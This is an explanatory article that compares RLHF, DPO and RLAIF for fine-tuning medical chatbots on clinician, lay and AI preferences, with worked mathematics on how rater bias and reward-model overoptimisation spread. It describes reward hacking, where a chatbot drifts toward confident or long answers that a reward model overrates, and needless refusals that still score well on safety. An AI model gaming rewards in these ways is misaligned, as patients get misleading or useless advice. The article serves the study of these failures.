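# Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models on Clinician Preferences: RLHF, DPO and RLAIF Compared on Safety and Accuracy

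## Fine-tuning a medical chatbot on ratings of its answers

A medical chatbot is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) that a developer has adapted to answer health questions. Much of that adaptation is preference fine-tuning, in which a rater compares answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones the rater chose. Raters may be doctors, patients, members of the public or other AI models. Three methods recur in the research: RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), DPO (direct preference optimisation) and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The developer has to choose both who judges the answers and how those judgements change the model, although papers often present the three methods as alternatives in a single choice. The choice of judge matters especially in medicine, because a rater who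 cannot tell whether an answer is correct will sometimes choose one that is convincing but wrong.

### From a patient's question to a changed model

Suppose a patient has just taken sumatriptan, a migraine drug, for the first time. She tells the chatbot that her chest feels tight and asks whether this is normal. Sumatriptan commonly causes chest tightness that has nothing to do with the heart. Rarely, it narrows the coronary arteries, which is why doctors avoid giving it to people with heart disease. A good answer must account for both facts.

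The chatbot begins as a pretrained model, which its developer has trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model has learned a good deal of pharmacology from this text, but it does not consistently answer questions. Given the patient's message, it might instead write what looks like the next post in a patients' forum.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with good answers, perhaps real doctors' replies, and trains the model to imitate them. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this to clinicians as, in many ways, training the model to mimic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that good example answers are slow and expensive to write, and that qualities such as safety or tone rarely come down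 to one correct reply. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

The developer has the model answer the same question twice. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the two replies differ. One is reassuring. It says that chest tightness is a common side effect of sumatriptan, usually does not come from the heart and tends to pass within a couple of hours, and it advises the user to rest and not take a second dose today. The other is urgent. It says that sumatriptan can cause chest tightness harmlessly but can also affect the heart's arteries, and that the user should call emergency services now because nobody can tell which it is over a chat. A rater reads both and picks the urgent one. The question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair. The pair does not record the rater's reason, so the data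 are the same whether the rater chose the urgent answer for its advice or because it sounded more confident.

In RLHF the developer next uses thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the chatbot to favour answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the reference model, which is usually the model produced by SFT. Without this penalty, the chatbot can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation. Raters don't have to read any answers during this stage. If the reward model has learned that raters favour urgent advice when symptoms are dangerous, it may apply that preference to a new case, such as a patient whose lips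 swell after taking an antibiotic. It may also score confident answers highly because it has learned that raters like them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a newer form of the reinforcement-learning step. The chatbot produces several answers to one question, and each answer gets a score. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The score can come from a reward model, a checklist or a comparison with a known diagnosis.

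DPO does not use the reward model. The developer trains the chatbot directly on the stored pair, making the urgent answer more probable than it was under the reference model and the reassuring answer less probable. Standard DPO does not generate or score new answers during training. This makes it simpler and usually more stable than reinforcement learning, but the chatbot can learn only from the answers in the pairs.

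### What the three names refer to

DPO is a training method that can use preferences from any source. RLAIF specifies that the preferences come from an AI model, while RLHF usually implies both human raters and a reinforcement-learning step. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing RLAIF as replacing or supplementing human raters while keeping reinforcement learning, and DPO as removing the separate reward model. The three are therefore not competing options, and a developer can run DPO on an AI model's judgements. If a DPO model trained on doctors' choices beats a reinforcement-learning model trained on GPT-4's choices, the result cannot show whether the doctors or the algorithm made the difference.

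Medical papers use the terms RLHF and RLAIF loosely. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) built LLaMA-Clinic, a model that writes clinic notes from recorded consultations. They used DPO in two stages, first in one they call RLAIF, guided by Google's Gemini Pro, and then in one they call RLHF, for which physicians labelled the model's own drafts. In *Hippocrates*, Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues (2024) likewise use the term "Medical RLAIF" for a procedure in which GPT-4 chose among answers to patients' questions and the model was trained with DPO.

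Some preference data involves no rater. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, describes an RLHF system with a reward model and a PPO stage, but nobody compared answers for it. Real doctors' replies automatically counted as preferred, and the rejected replies came from a language model told to answer as a non-expert. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) reports nearly the reverse, with the doctor's original reply as the rejected answer and a more soothing rewrite as the preferred one. Training on these "preferences" therefore pushed the first model towards the way doctors write and the second away from it.

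Even the clearest cases mix human and AI feedback. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes how Google trained AMIE, its research chatbot for medical consultations. AMIE's reward model learned from 470 pairs of dialogue replies compared by human raters, 2,184 pairs scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 1,573 pairs of cardiology and breast cancer recommendations in which the human expert's version counted as better by default. By contrast, *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) presents NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge instructions. Its developers used PPO with no human labels and based the reward on how well simulated patients understood the instructions.

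Studies that use lay raters are the hardest to find. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with recent experience of mental illness about what they wanted from a therapist. GPT-5 then ranked the chatbot's answers while playing patients whose profiles came from the survey, so the participants supplied the priorities but did not judge the answers themselves. General-purpose chatbots are the nearest case of reinforcement learning on lay judgements, but *Large language models for mental health* (2024) considers it highly unlikely that mental health patients or clinicians rated the data behind them.

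| Who judges | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | AMIE, with AI judgements mixed in: *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* | LLaMA-Clinic, last stage: Wang and colleagues |
| Lay person | No specifically medical example | Nearest case, with GPT-5 standing in for patients: Beikzadeh and colleagues |
| AI model | NoteAid-Chatbot: *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* | Hippocrates: Acikgoz and colleagues |

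### What "better" can mean

Researchers who test the resulting chatbots report quite different outcomes, and a gain on one need not bring a gain on the next.

Exam accuracy is the share of medical licensing-style exam questions that the model answers correctly. Savage and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from such questions and had at least two physicians grade each free-text answer, which is stricter than the usual matching of a letter. Exam accuracy is objective and easy to measure. It tests recall of facts, such as sumatriptan's ability to constrict coronary arteries, but is weak evidence of how the model would answer a frightened patient.

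A rubric score comes from a list of checkable criteria, each worth some points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by physicians. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a HealthBench score is the points an answer earns, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive points available. An invented rubric for the chest-tightness question might give 10 points for urging immediate care, 5 for naming the side effect and 5 for warning against a second dose. The reassuring answer and a bare instruction to call an ambulance would then each score 50%, although a patient having a heart attack would be far better off with the instruction to call an ambulance.

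Clinicians' ratings of harm measure safety more directly. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians score answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and, separately, on accuracy, and counted any score of −1 or below as a failure. Wang and colleagues instead asked one physician how severe and how likely the harm from a faulty note would be. This distinguishes trivial errors from dangerous ones, but a single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence for a safety claim.

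Hallucinations are claims with no basis in the patient's record or in medical knowledge. They need to be counted separately from diagnostic accuracy, because an answer can contain both the right diagnosis and an invented test result. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed 100 fertility cases. Two versions of a model scored nearly the same on diagnostic accuracy, at 4.04 and 3.99, but their hallucination rates were 18.6% and 15.0%.

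A missed emergency is a failure to send someone to urgent care who needs it. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a set of health questions whose criteria, including emergency referral, had strong agreement from physicians. Savage and colleagues instead tested triage by having models sort real patient messages into urgent and non-urgent. They summarised the result as an F1 score, which combines missed urgent messages with false alarms. This is awkward for measuring safety because very different mixtures of the two errors can produce the same score, and a missed heart attack may be fatal while a false alarm takes up some of a clinic's time.

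A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and refuse needlessly. If it tells every patient that it is only an AI and cannot advise, the woman with the tight chest learns nothing from it. It can still score very well on harm and hallucination, because it states nothing false and recommends nothing dangerous. Elhassan and colleagues used text-matching rules to identify refusal-like replies and test whether clinicians disfavored cautious answers.

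The reassuring answer shows that an answer can be accurate without being safe. A pharmacist checking it line by line would find no error, because the side effect is common, is usually harmless and tends to pass. The advice would work for most patients, but it is dangerous for the patient with undiagnosed heart disease because of what it leaves out. Conversely, a reply that told the patient sumatriptan never affects the chest, so she must be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance, would be wrong about the drug but would still get her to hospital.

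Clinicians' ratings show both patterns. In the data of Elhassan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on accuracy in 35.4% of ratings and on harmlessness in 15.7%. Many of its accuracy failures probably came from misreading heart tracings. Llama3.3-Meditron, an open medical model, had no accuracy failures but failed on harmlessness in 14.8% of ratings. The contrast for Meditron is somewhat uncertain because the confidence interval around its accuracy score is more than four times as wide as the one around its harmlessness score, which suggests that it received far fewer accuracy ratings. The models also faced different mixes of cases, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

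### Why clinicians' time runs short

Judging the two sumatriptan answers properly takes someone who knows the drug and can recognize an emergency. Such people are expensive and already busy. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its costs in unusual detail. For 7,034 medical questions, 111 physicians chose between pairs of answers and revised scoring criteria that an AI model had drafted. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, at $24 an hour, which is well below what doctors earn in many countries.

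That comes to a little over five minutes and about $2.16 per question. Three physicians labelled every pair because doctors disagree (they were unanimous on only 55.2% of the pairs), and each set of criteria went through at least two more reviews. If the 632 hours cover all of this, each task took around a minute, which is a short time to compare two full medical answers. Acikgoz and colleagues paid $120 for GPT-4's labels on a dataset of 15,258 samples, less than a cent each. Developers also want far more pairs than doctors can supply. *UltraMedical* (2024) describes training on about 100,000 pairs with AI labels. At the physicians' pace in *ClinAlign*, labelling that many would take one doctor more than four years of full-time work.

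The labelling has to be repeated because each round of training changes the chatbot's answers, and the old pairs come to reflect mistakes it no longer makes. For this reason, Wang and colleagues wanted physicians to judge drafts from the latest version. They stopped after two rounds, partly because of the time involved, but physician labelling still took longer than any other step in the project, including the computing.

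Most designs in this field aim to get more out of those clinician hours. A reward model learns from a few thousand judgements and can then score any number of new answers. Savage and colleagues made preference pairs from an exam's answer key, which takes no clinician time, by pairing the correct option with a random wrong one. However, no such key exists for the patient with the tight chest. Clinicians can also train the judge instead of the chatbot. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a clinician picks the best of five candidate assessments of a psychiatric consultation, and DPO uses those choices to improve an AI evaluator. Another option is for clinicians to write down their standards. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to condense the revised criteria into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 then used to produce scoring criteria for 16,872 further questions without a physician writing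 any.

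## What the mathematics predicts about raters' errors

Designs that use a few thousand judgements to shape all of a chatbot's answers also spread any mistakes in those judgements. How far a mistake spreads depends on its kind, and the equations behind RLHF and DPO give fairly definite predictions for each. The equations involve only logarithms and exponentials.

### From raters' choices to a reward

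Take one question with two possible answers, A and B. Both methods usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that raters choose A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning except by comparison with another answer's.

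Nobody can observe the rewards, so the developer fits a reward model to the raters' choices. For one preference pair the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and the developer averages it over all pairs. The loss is close to zero when the reward model already scores the preferred answer much higher, and large when it has the order backwards. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is smallest where σ(gap) = 0.7, which means a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore reproduces the raters' split. Whether A is correct does not enter into it.

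PrivMedChat, whose preferred replies all came from real doctors, uses this loss. Bhujel generated the rejected replies by asking the language model for concise, high-level guidance without a detailed differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms). A reward model can do well on such pairs by favouring detail, whether or not it is correct. It might score a curt instruction to call an ambulance more like a rejected reply than a preferred one.

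### The objective and its optimum

Write p(y) for the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y, and p₀(y) for the same probability under the reference model. The reinforcement-learning stage looks for the p that maximises

average reward under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained chatbot's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

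This problem has an exact solution:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match. The objective is therefore largest when p = q.

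The effect of β is easiest to see in the odds between two answers:

q(A)/q(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. For other values of β, the raters' odds are first raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.05, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the next. In effect, a developer who chooses a smaller β trusts the ratings more relative to the reference model.

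### Deriving the DPO loss

The solution gives the best model for a given reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts it to find the reward for which a given model is best. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Start from the rearranged solution, with the chatbot p in the place of q: r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's reward from the preferred one's. Both contain the same β log Z, which cancels: r(preferred) − r(rejected) = β log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)).
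3. Put this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that raters choose the preferred answer is now σ of an expression that contains only the two models' probabilities.
4. Take the negative logarithm, as for the reward model, and average over the pairs.

The result is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)))

The cancellation in step 2 makes the method practical, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write and nobody can compute it exactly.

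Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The effect is stronger for pairs that the chatbot currently ranks the other way round. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a naive version without it could make the model degenerate. But it also means that a pair in which the rater chose the worse answer has the strongest effect once the chatbot has learned to favour the better one.

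### Where RLHF and DPO agree, and where they part

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under certain conditions. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that some model in the class being trained can express the true reward as a ratio of probabilities. The preference pairs must also be plentiful and cover the answers the chatbot might give, both methods must use the same reference model and β, and both training runs must reach their optimum. Under these conditions, raters' errors affect both methods identically, and switching between them cannot remove the errors.

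The two methods can produce different results in practice even when they share an objective. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift when models were trained to write positive film reviews, even when PPO could use the true reward. The models were small by present standards, and PPO may do better on other tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude in their statistical survey that a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the assumptions are doubtful, while DPO suits cases where the chatbot itself can capture the pattern of preferences.

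One reason for the differences is that standard DPO learns only from its stored pairs. If none of them contains a reply that tells a patient to double her dose, nothing in the loss directly discourages such a reply. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot may produce the dangerous reply itself during training and get a low score for it. This works only if the reward model scores the reply correctly, which it may fail to do if the reply is unlike anything in its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still fail on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

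DPO can also lower the probability of both answers in a pair, because its loss depends only on how far apart two ratios are. Each ratio is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.30, the rejected one with 0.20, and other answers the remaining 0.50. One trained model raises the preferred answer to 0.60 and cuts the rejected one to 0.04, so the ratios are 2 and 0.2, a factor of ten apart. A second model cuts the preferred answer to 0.15 and the rejected one to 0.01. Its ratios are 0.5 and 0.05, also a factor of ten apart, so its DPO loss is the same. But the second model gives answers that no rater compared 84% of the time, against 36% for the first. Such drift is one possible explanation when a DPO model collapses, as one did in infertility care.

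If only one rater sees each pair, every recorded preference is 100 to 0, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens without limit. Xia and colleagues note that nearly deterministic preferences can lead DPO to overfit the data and ignore the drift penalty. One proposed alternative, identity preference optimisation, uses the probability of being preferred without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but that probability is also misleading if most raters are wrong about an answer.

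### A persuasive wrong answer

Suppose the patient with chest tightness can get one of two replies. The correct reply says that the drug can affect the heart's arteries and that she should call emergency services. The wrong reply tells her, warmly and confidently, that the drug never affects the heart. The reference model gives the correct reply with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. When lay raters compare the two, 70% prefer the wrong one.

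The raters' odds in favour of the wrong reply are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the reference model's odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. At β = 1 the trained model's odds are

0.667 × 2.33 = 1.56

and the wrong reply's probability is 1.56/2.56, or about 61%. At β = 0.1 the raters' odds go to the tenth power:

0.667 × 2.33¹⁰ = 0.667 × 4,784 ≈ 3,189

The figure of 4,784 comes from the unrounded 7/3. The wrong reply's probability is now 3,189/3,190, or 99.97%. The table gives the result for the four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in their film-review experiment.

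| β | Factor applied to the reference odds | Wrong reply | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.97% | about 1 in 3,190 |
| 0.05 | 22.9 million | over 99.99999% | about 1 in 15 million |

At β = 0.1, the chatbot almost never gives the correct reply, although three raters in ten chose it. This happens even when the reward model, if there is one, fits the raters perfectly and the optimiser finds the true maximum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the figures are limits that it tends towards.

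Even a small majority of mistaken raters can make the chatbot give the wrong reply more often. If 60% of raters preferred the wrong reply, the chatbot would give it 97.5% of the time at β = 0.1, up from 40% before fine-tuning. If 51% preferred it, the chatbot would give it about 50% of the time. Xia and colleagues similarly warn against very small values of β, which can amplify slight reward differences and make training unstable.

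The drift penalty is a weak safeguard against such a reversal. Moving from 40% to 99.97% on this question produces a KL divergence of only 0.91. If the chatbot made a reversal like this on one question in a hundred and changed nowhere else, its average drift would be about 0.009, which a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice.

### Random mistakes and shared misconceptions

A low β is harmless, even useful, when most raters prefer the correct reply. If only 30% prefer the wrong one, because they are tired or clicked carelessly, the same calculation at β = 0.1 gives the wrong reply a probability of about 0.014%. Scattered errors therefore matter less than errors that pull raters towards the same wrong answer.

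Developers often have several people rate each pair and take the majority. Suppose each of three raters errs independently 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

With eleven raters the figure falls to 7.8%. Now suppose a shared misconception makes each rater prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 78.4%

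The majority of eleven such raters chooses wrongly 92.2% of the time. Adding raters makes the label a better record of what people like, but a worse guide to which reply is correct. Training on the majority's choice passes this error on to the model. In the worked example at β = 1, replacing single raters with majorities of three raises the probability that the model gives the wrong reply from 61% to 71%.

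Agreement between raters cannot show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Three raters are unanimous 37% of the time whether each errs 30% or 70% of the time, because the probability is 0.3³ + 0.7³ in both cases. High agreement, including agreement between doctors, rules out much carelessness, but the raters could still be making the same mistake.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested the effect of random labelling noise. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and drew noisy labels from its scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, along nearly the same curve as those trained on noise-free labels, though the fit was slightly looser. In this design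 the better answer is always more likely to win its comparison, so enough data will recover the right order. The same error rate would do far more damage if the wrong labels were all on one topic, such as chest pain.

### AI judges and a handful of expert labels

An AI judge's errors are more like a misconception than a careless click, because the same model tends to repeat its mistake when asked the same question again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, a preference for answers in a certain position, and bias from the judge's own knowledge. A developer can largely cancel the position effect by presenting each pair in both orders, but no similar adjustment can fill a gap in the judge's knowledge, such as a missing fact about sumatriptan.

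A panel of different AI judges would help if their errors were independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested only one model family, but it cites earlier research that found errors in the same directions across families. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive and calls for replication. To the extent that the pattern holds, three AI judges are closer to the 78.4% case than to the 21.6% case.

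A judge can also agree with people on most individual judgements and still be consistently biased. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 and human volunteers compare summaries written by a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model. People chose the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 with a simple instruction chose them only 47% of the time, although it agreed with people on 70% of individual judgements, more than the 65% on which people agreed with one another. The simple instruction had led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the instruction also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 chose the DPO summaries 54% of the time, though its agreement with people fell to 67%.

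Since AI labels are cheap and expert labels are not, many developers would like to combine a large number of one with a few of the other. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the error in each training step into its parts. With AI labels alone, the expected squared error is

B² + (noise in one AI label)/N

where B is the AI judge's bias and N the number of AI labels. More labels shrink the noise and leave B² where it was. An unbiased correction, which uses n expert labels to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it, removes B². But it brings in noise of its own, proportional to 1/n, and except in a special case no number of AI labels can push the error below that floor.

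Frankel and colleagues therefore accept a little bias when expert labels are scarce. In an invented example, suppose B² is 0.04 and the expert floor is 1/n, where n is the number of expert labels. With ten labels the floor is 0.1, so the full correction is worse than no correction, and the best blend of the two has an error of 0.029. With a thousand labels the floor drops to 0.001, and the best blend is almost the full correction. The method adjusts this balance during training, and it beat earlier ways of combining labels on general-purpose tasks. Minimising average error is a questionable aim for a medical chatbot, because the remaining bias could be concentrated in a rare kind of emergency and barely affect the average.

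Xia and colleagues propose a debiased DPO that computes the loss on the AI labels, then subtracts an estimate of how much those labels distort it, taken from pairs that carry both an AI and a human label. Pooling the two kinds of label does not in general correct the bias. To test their method, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset and restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. On film reviews, ordinary DPO with the pooled labels beat the starting model in 83.9% of comparisons. The debiased version beat it in 93.3%, and a model trained entirely on true labels did so in 96.1%.

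The gain is large, but the labels were flipped at random. A random 40% error rate shrinks the reward gap between two answers without reversing it, so the experiment simulates a careless judge more than a misinformed one. The correction should in principle handle consistent bias too, as long as the doubly labelled pairs include the kinds of questions the AI judge gets wrong. But it can only move the AI labels towards the human ones. If the AI judge and the human raters share a misconception, their labels match, the estimated distortion is zero, and the chatbot is trained on the uncorrected mistake.

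### Overoptimisation

The worked example assumed a reward model that reproduces raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models make errors, and heavy optimisation makes those errors matter more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models using PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model is used to select the one it scores highest.

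As optimisation went on, the smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a governs the early gain and b the later loss. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak loses the whole gain. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain is lost at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

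Larger reward models and more comparisons both postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. AMIE had only 470 human-rated dialogue pairs, but the threshold may not apply to it, because its reward model also learned from other data and today's reward models start from much stronger language models. The drift penalty was less useful than its role in the theory suggests. It acted like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

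Their explanation for the decline fits the contrast between noise and bias. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus random, normally distributed noise, then choosing high-scoring answers partly selects answers whose noise happens to be positive, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in score, but never negative. A falling gold score must therefore have another cause, most likely a pattern that holds in the training data but not outside it. For instance, longer answers might usually be better among the pairs that raters saw, but no longer be better once the chatbot has learned to write far longer ones.

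Later work found the same problem in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the curve fit well. Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem, because the chatbot's own probabilities then serve as the reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

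Aouad and colleagues also accounted for the amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Because of the logarithm, the returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from about 7,000 comparisons, the number of questions that doctors labelled for *ClinAlign*, to the 100,000 or so AI-labelled pairs of *UltraMedical* raises the square root of log M by only 14%. A developer may therefore gain more from better labels than from many more of the same quality.

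Other remedies address the reward model's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe averaging several reward models, or subtracting a penalty where the score seems unreliable. Collecting fresh ratings on the chatbot's latest answers, as Wang and colleagues did, should also help. These remedies bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but they don't correct the raters' own errors. Several reward models trained on the same misled raters will give similar scores with low uncertainty, even where the raters were wrong.

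Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments left out raters who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, because the gold model was correct by definition. In a medical chatbot, the reward model differs from the raters' preferences, and those preferences also differ from the truth. Where the raters are far from the truth, fitting the reward model to them more closely can even do harm, because it will learn a misconception that a poorly fitted model might have missed.

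### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Statisticians have tried to account for differences in rater quality. In a common model that Liu and colleagues describe, each rater has a reliability k and chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))). A rater with a large k nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward, and one with k = 0 chooses at random. A single number per rater is crude, since a cardiologist may be excellent on chest pain and mediocre on rashes. Newer models let reliability vary with the type of question.

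A misinformed rater would have a negative k, but a developer cannot tell from the comparisons alone which raters are misinformed, because reversing the sign of every k and every reward leaves each predicted choice unchanged. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, the comparisons are the same whether those raters are right or wrong. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside information, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the judgement of an expert whom there is independent reason to trust on that question.

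Average accuracy may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the reference model is right 60% of the time on every question, and 70% of raters prefer the correct answer on nine questions in ten but the wrong answer on the tenth. Training at β = 0.1 raises overall accuracy from 60% to about 90%, which would look like a large improvement on most benchmarks. On the questions where raters are misled, accuracy falls from 60% to 0.03%. If those are the emergencies that look harmless, the chatbot has become much more dangerous even though its average accuracy is much higher.

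The 70% in all these calculations is an assumption. The theory predicts the outcome of a given bias, but the bias itself has to be measured by asking people to judge answers whose correctness someone else has already established. In medicine, it could differ between patients and doctors and between types of question.

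## Rating studies: what clinicians and lay people prefer

Several research groups have asked doctors, patients and members of the public to judge medical answers, and some also had physicians assess the answers' accuracy or safety. Their results show roughly how often raters favour a bad answer. Clinicians seldom prefer an answer they consider less safe, but in many comparisons they see no difference in safety and choose for other reasons. In the most informative experiment with lay people, participants rated inaccurate AI answers only slightly lower than accurate ones.

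### Clinicians' votes and their own safety ratings

In the largest of these studies, Elhassan and colleagues used MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform on which clinicians judge AI answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The 9,236 questions covered 76 specialties and ranged from one-line queries to full case descriptions. The clinicians also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could check whether clinicians vote for the answer they consider safer.

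Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their most direct evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, for which they had the clinician's scores and the other data they needed on both answers. In 4.0% of these, the chosen answer had a lower harmlessness score than the rejected one, and in another 42% the two scores were tied.

| Chosen answer's score | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
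|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

So when the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. These figures are much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. If both answers are harmless, the clinician has to choose on something else, and a five-point scale hides small differences, so a tie doesn't show that the clinician disregarded safety. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria, which also covered clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

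Some of this agreement may be artificial, because each clinician both voted and scored the answers, and may have scored their chosen answer generously to be consistent. More importantly, the same gap in knowledge can make both the vote and the scores wrong. A clinician who doesn't know that sumatriptan can narrow the coronary arteries will vote for the reassuring answer and also score it as harmless. The comparison tests whether clinicians vote in line with their beliefs about safety, but nobody checked those beliefs against patient outcomes.

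Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from features of the two answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which here is 0 for predictions no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect ones. It was 0.551 with harmlessness and accuracy scores alone, 0.588 with "surface" features, and 0.731 with all the features together. These values mean that the predictions gave the clinician's actual choice a probability (geometric mean) of about 73%, 75% and 83%, respectively.

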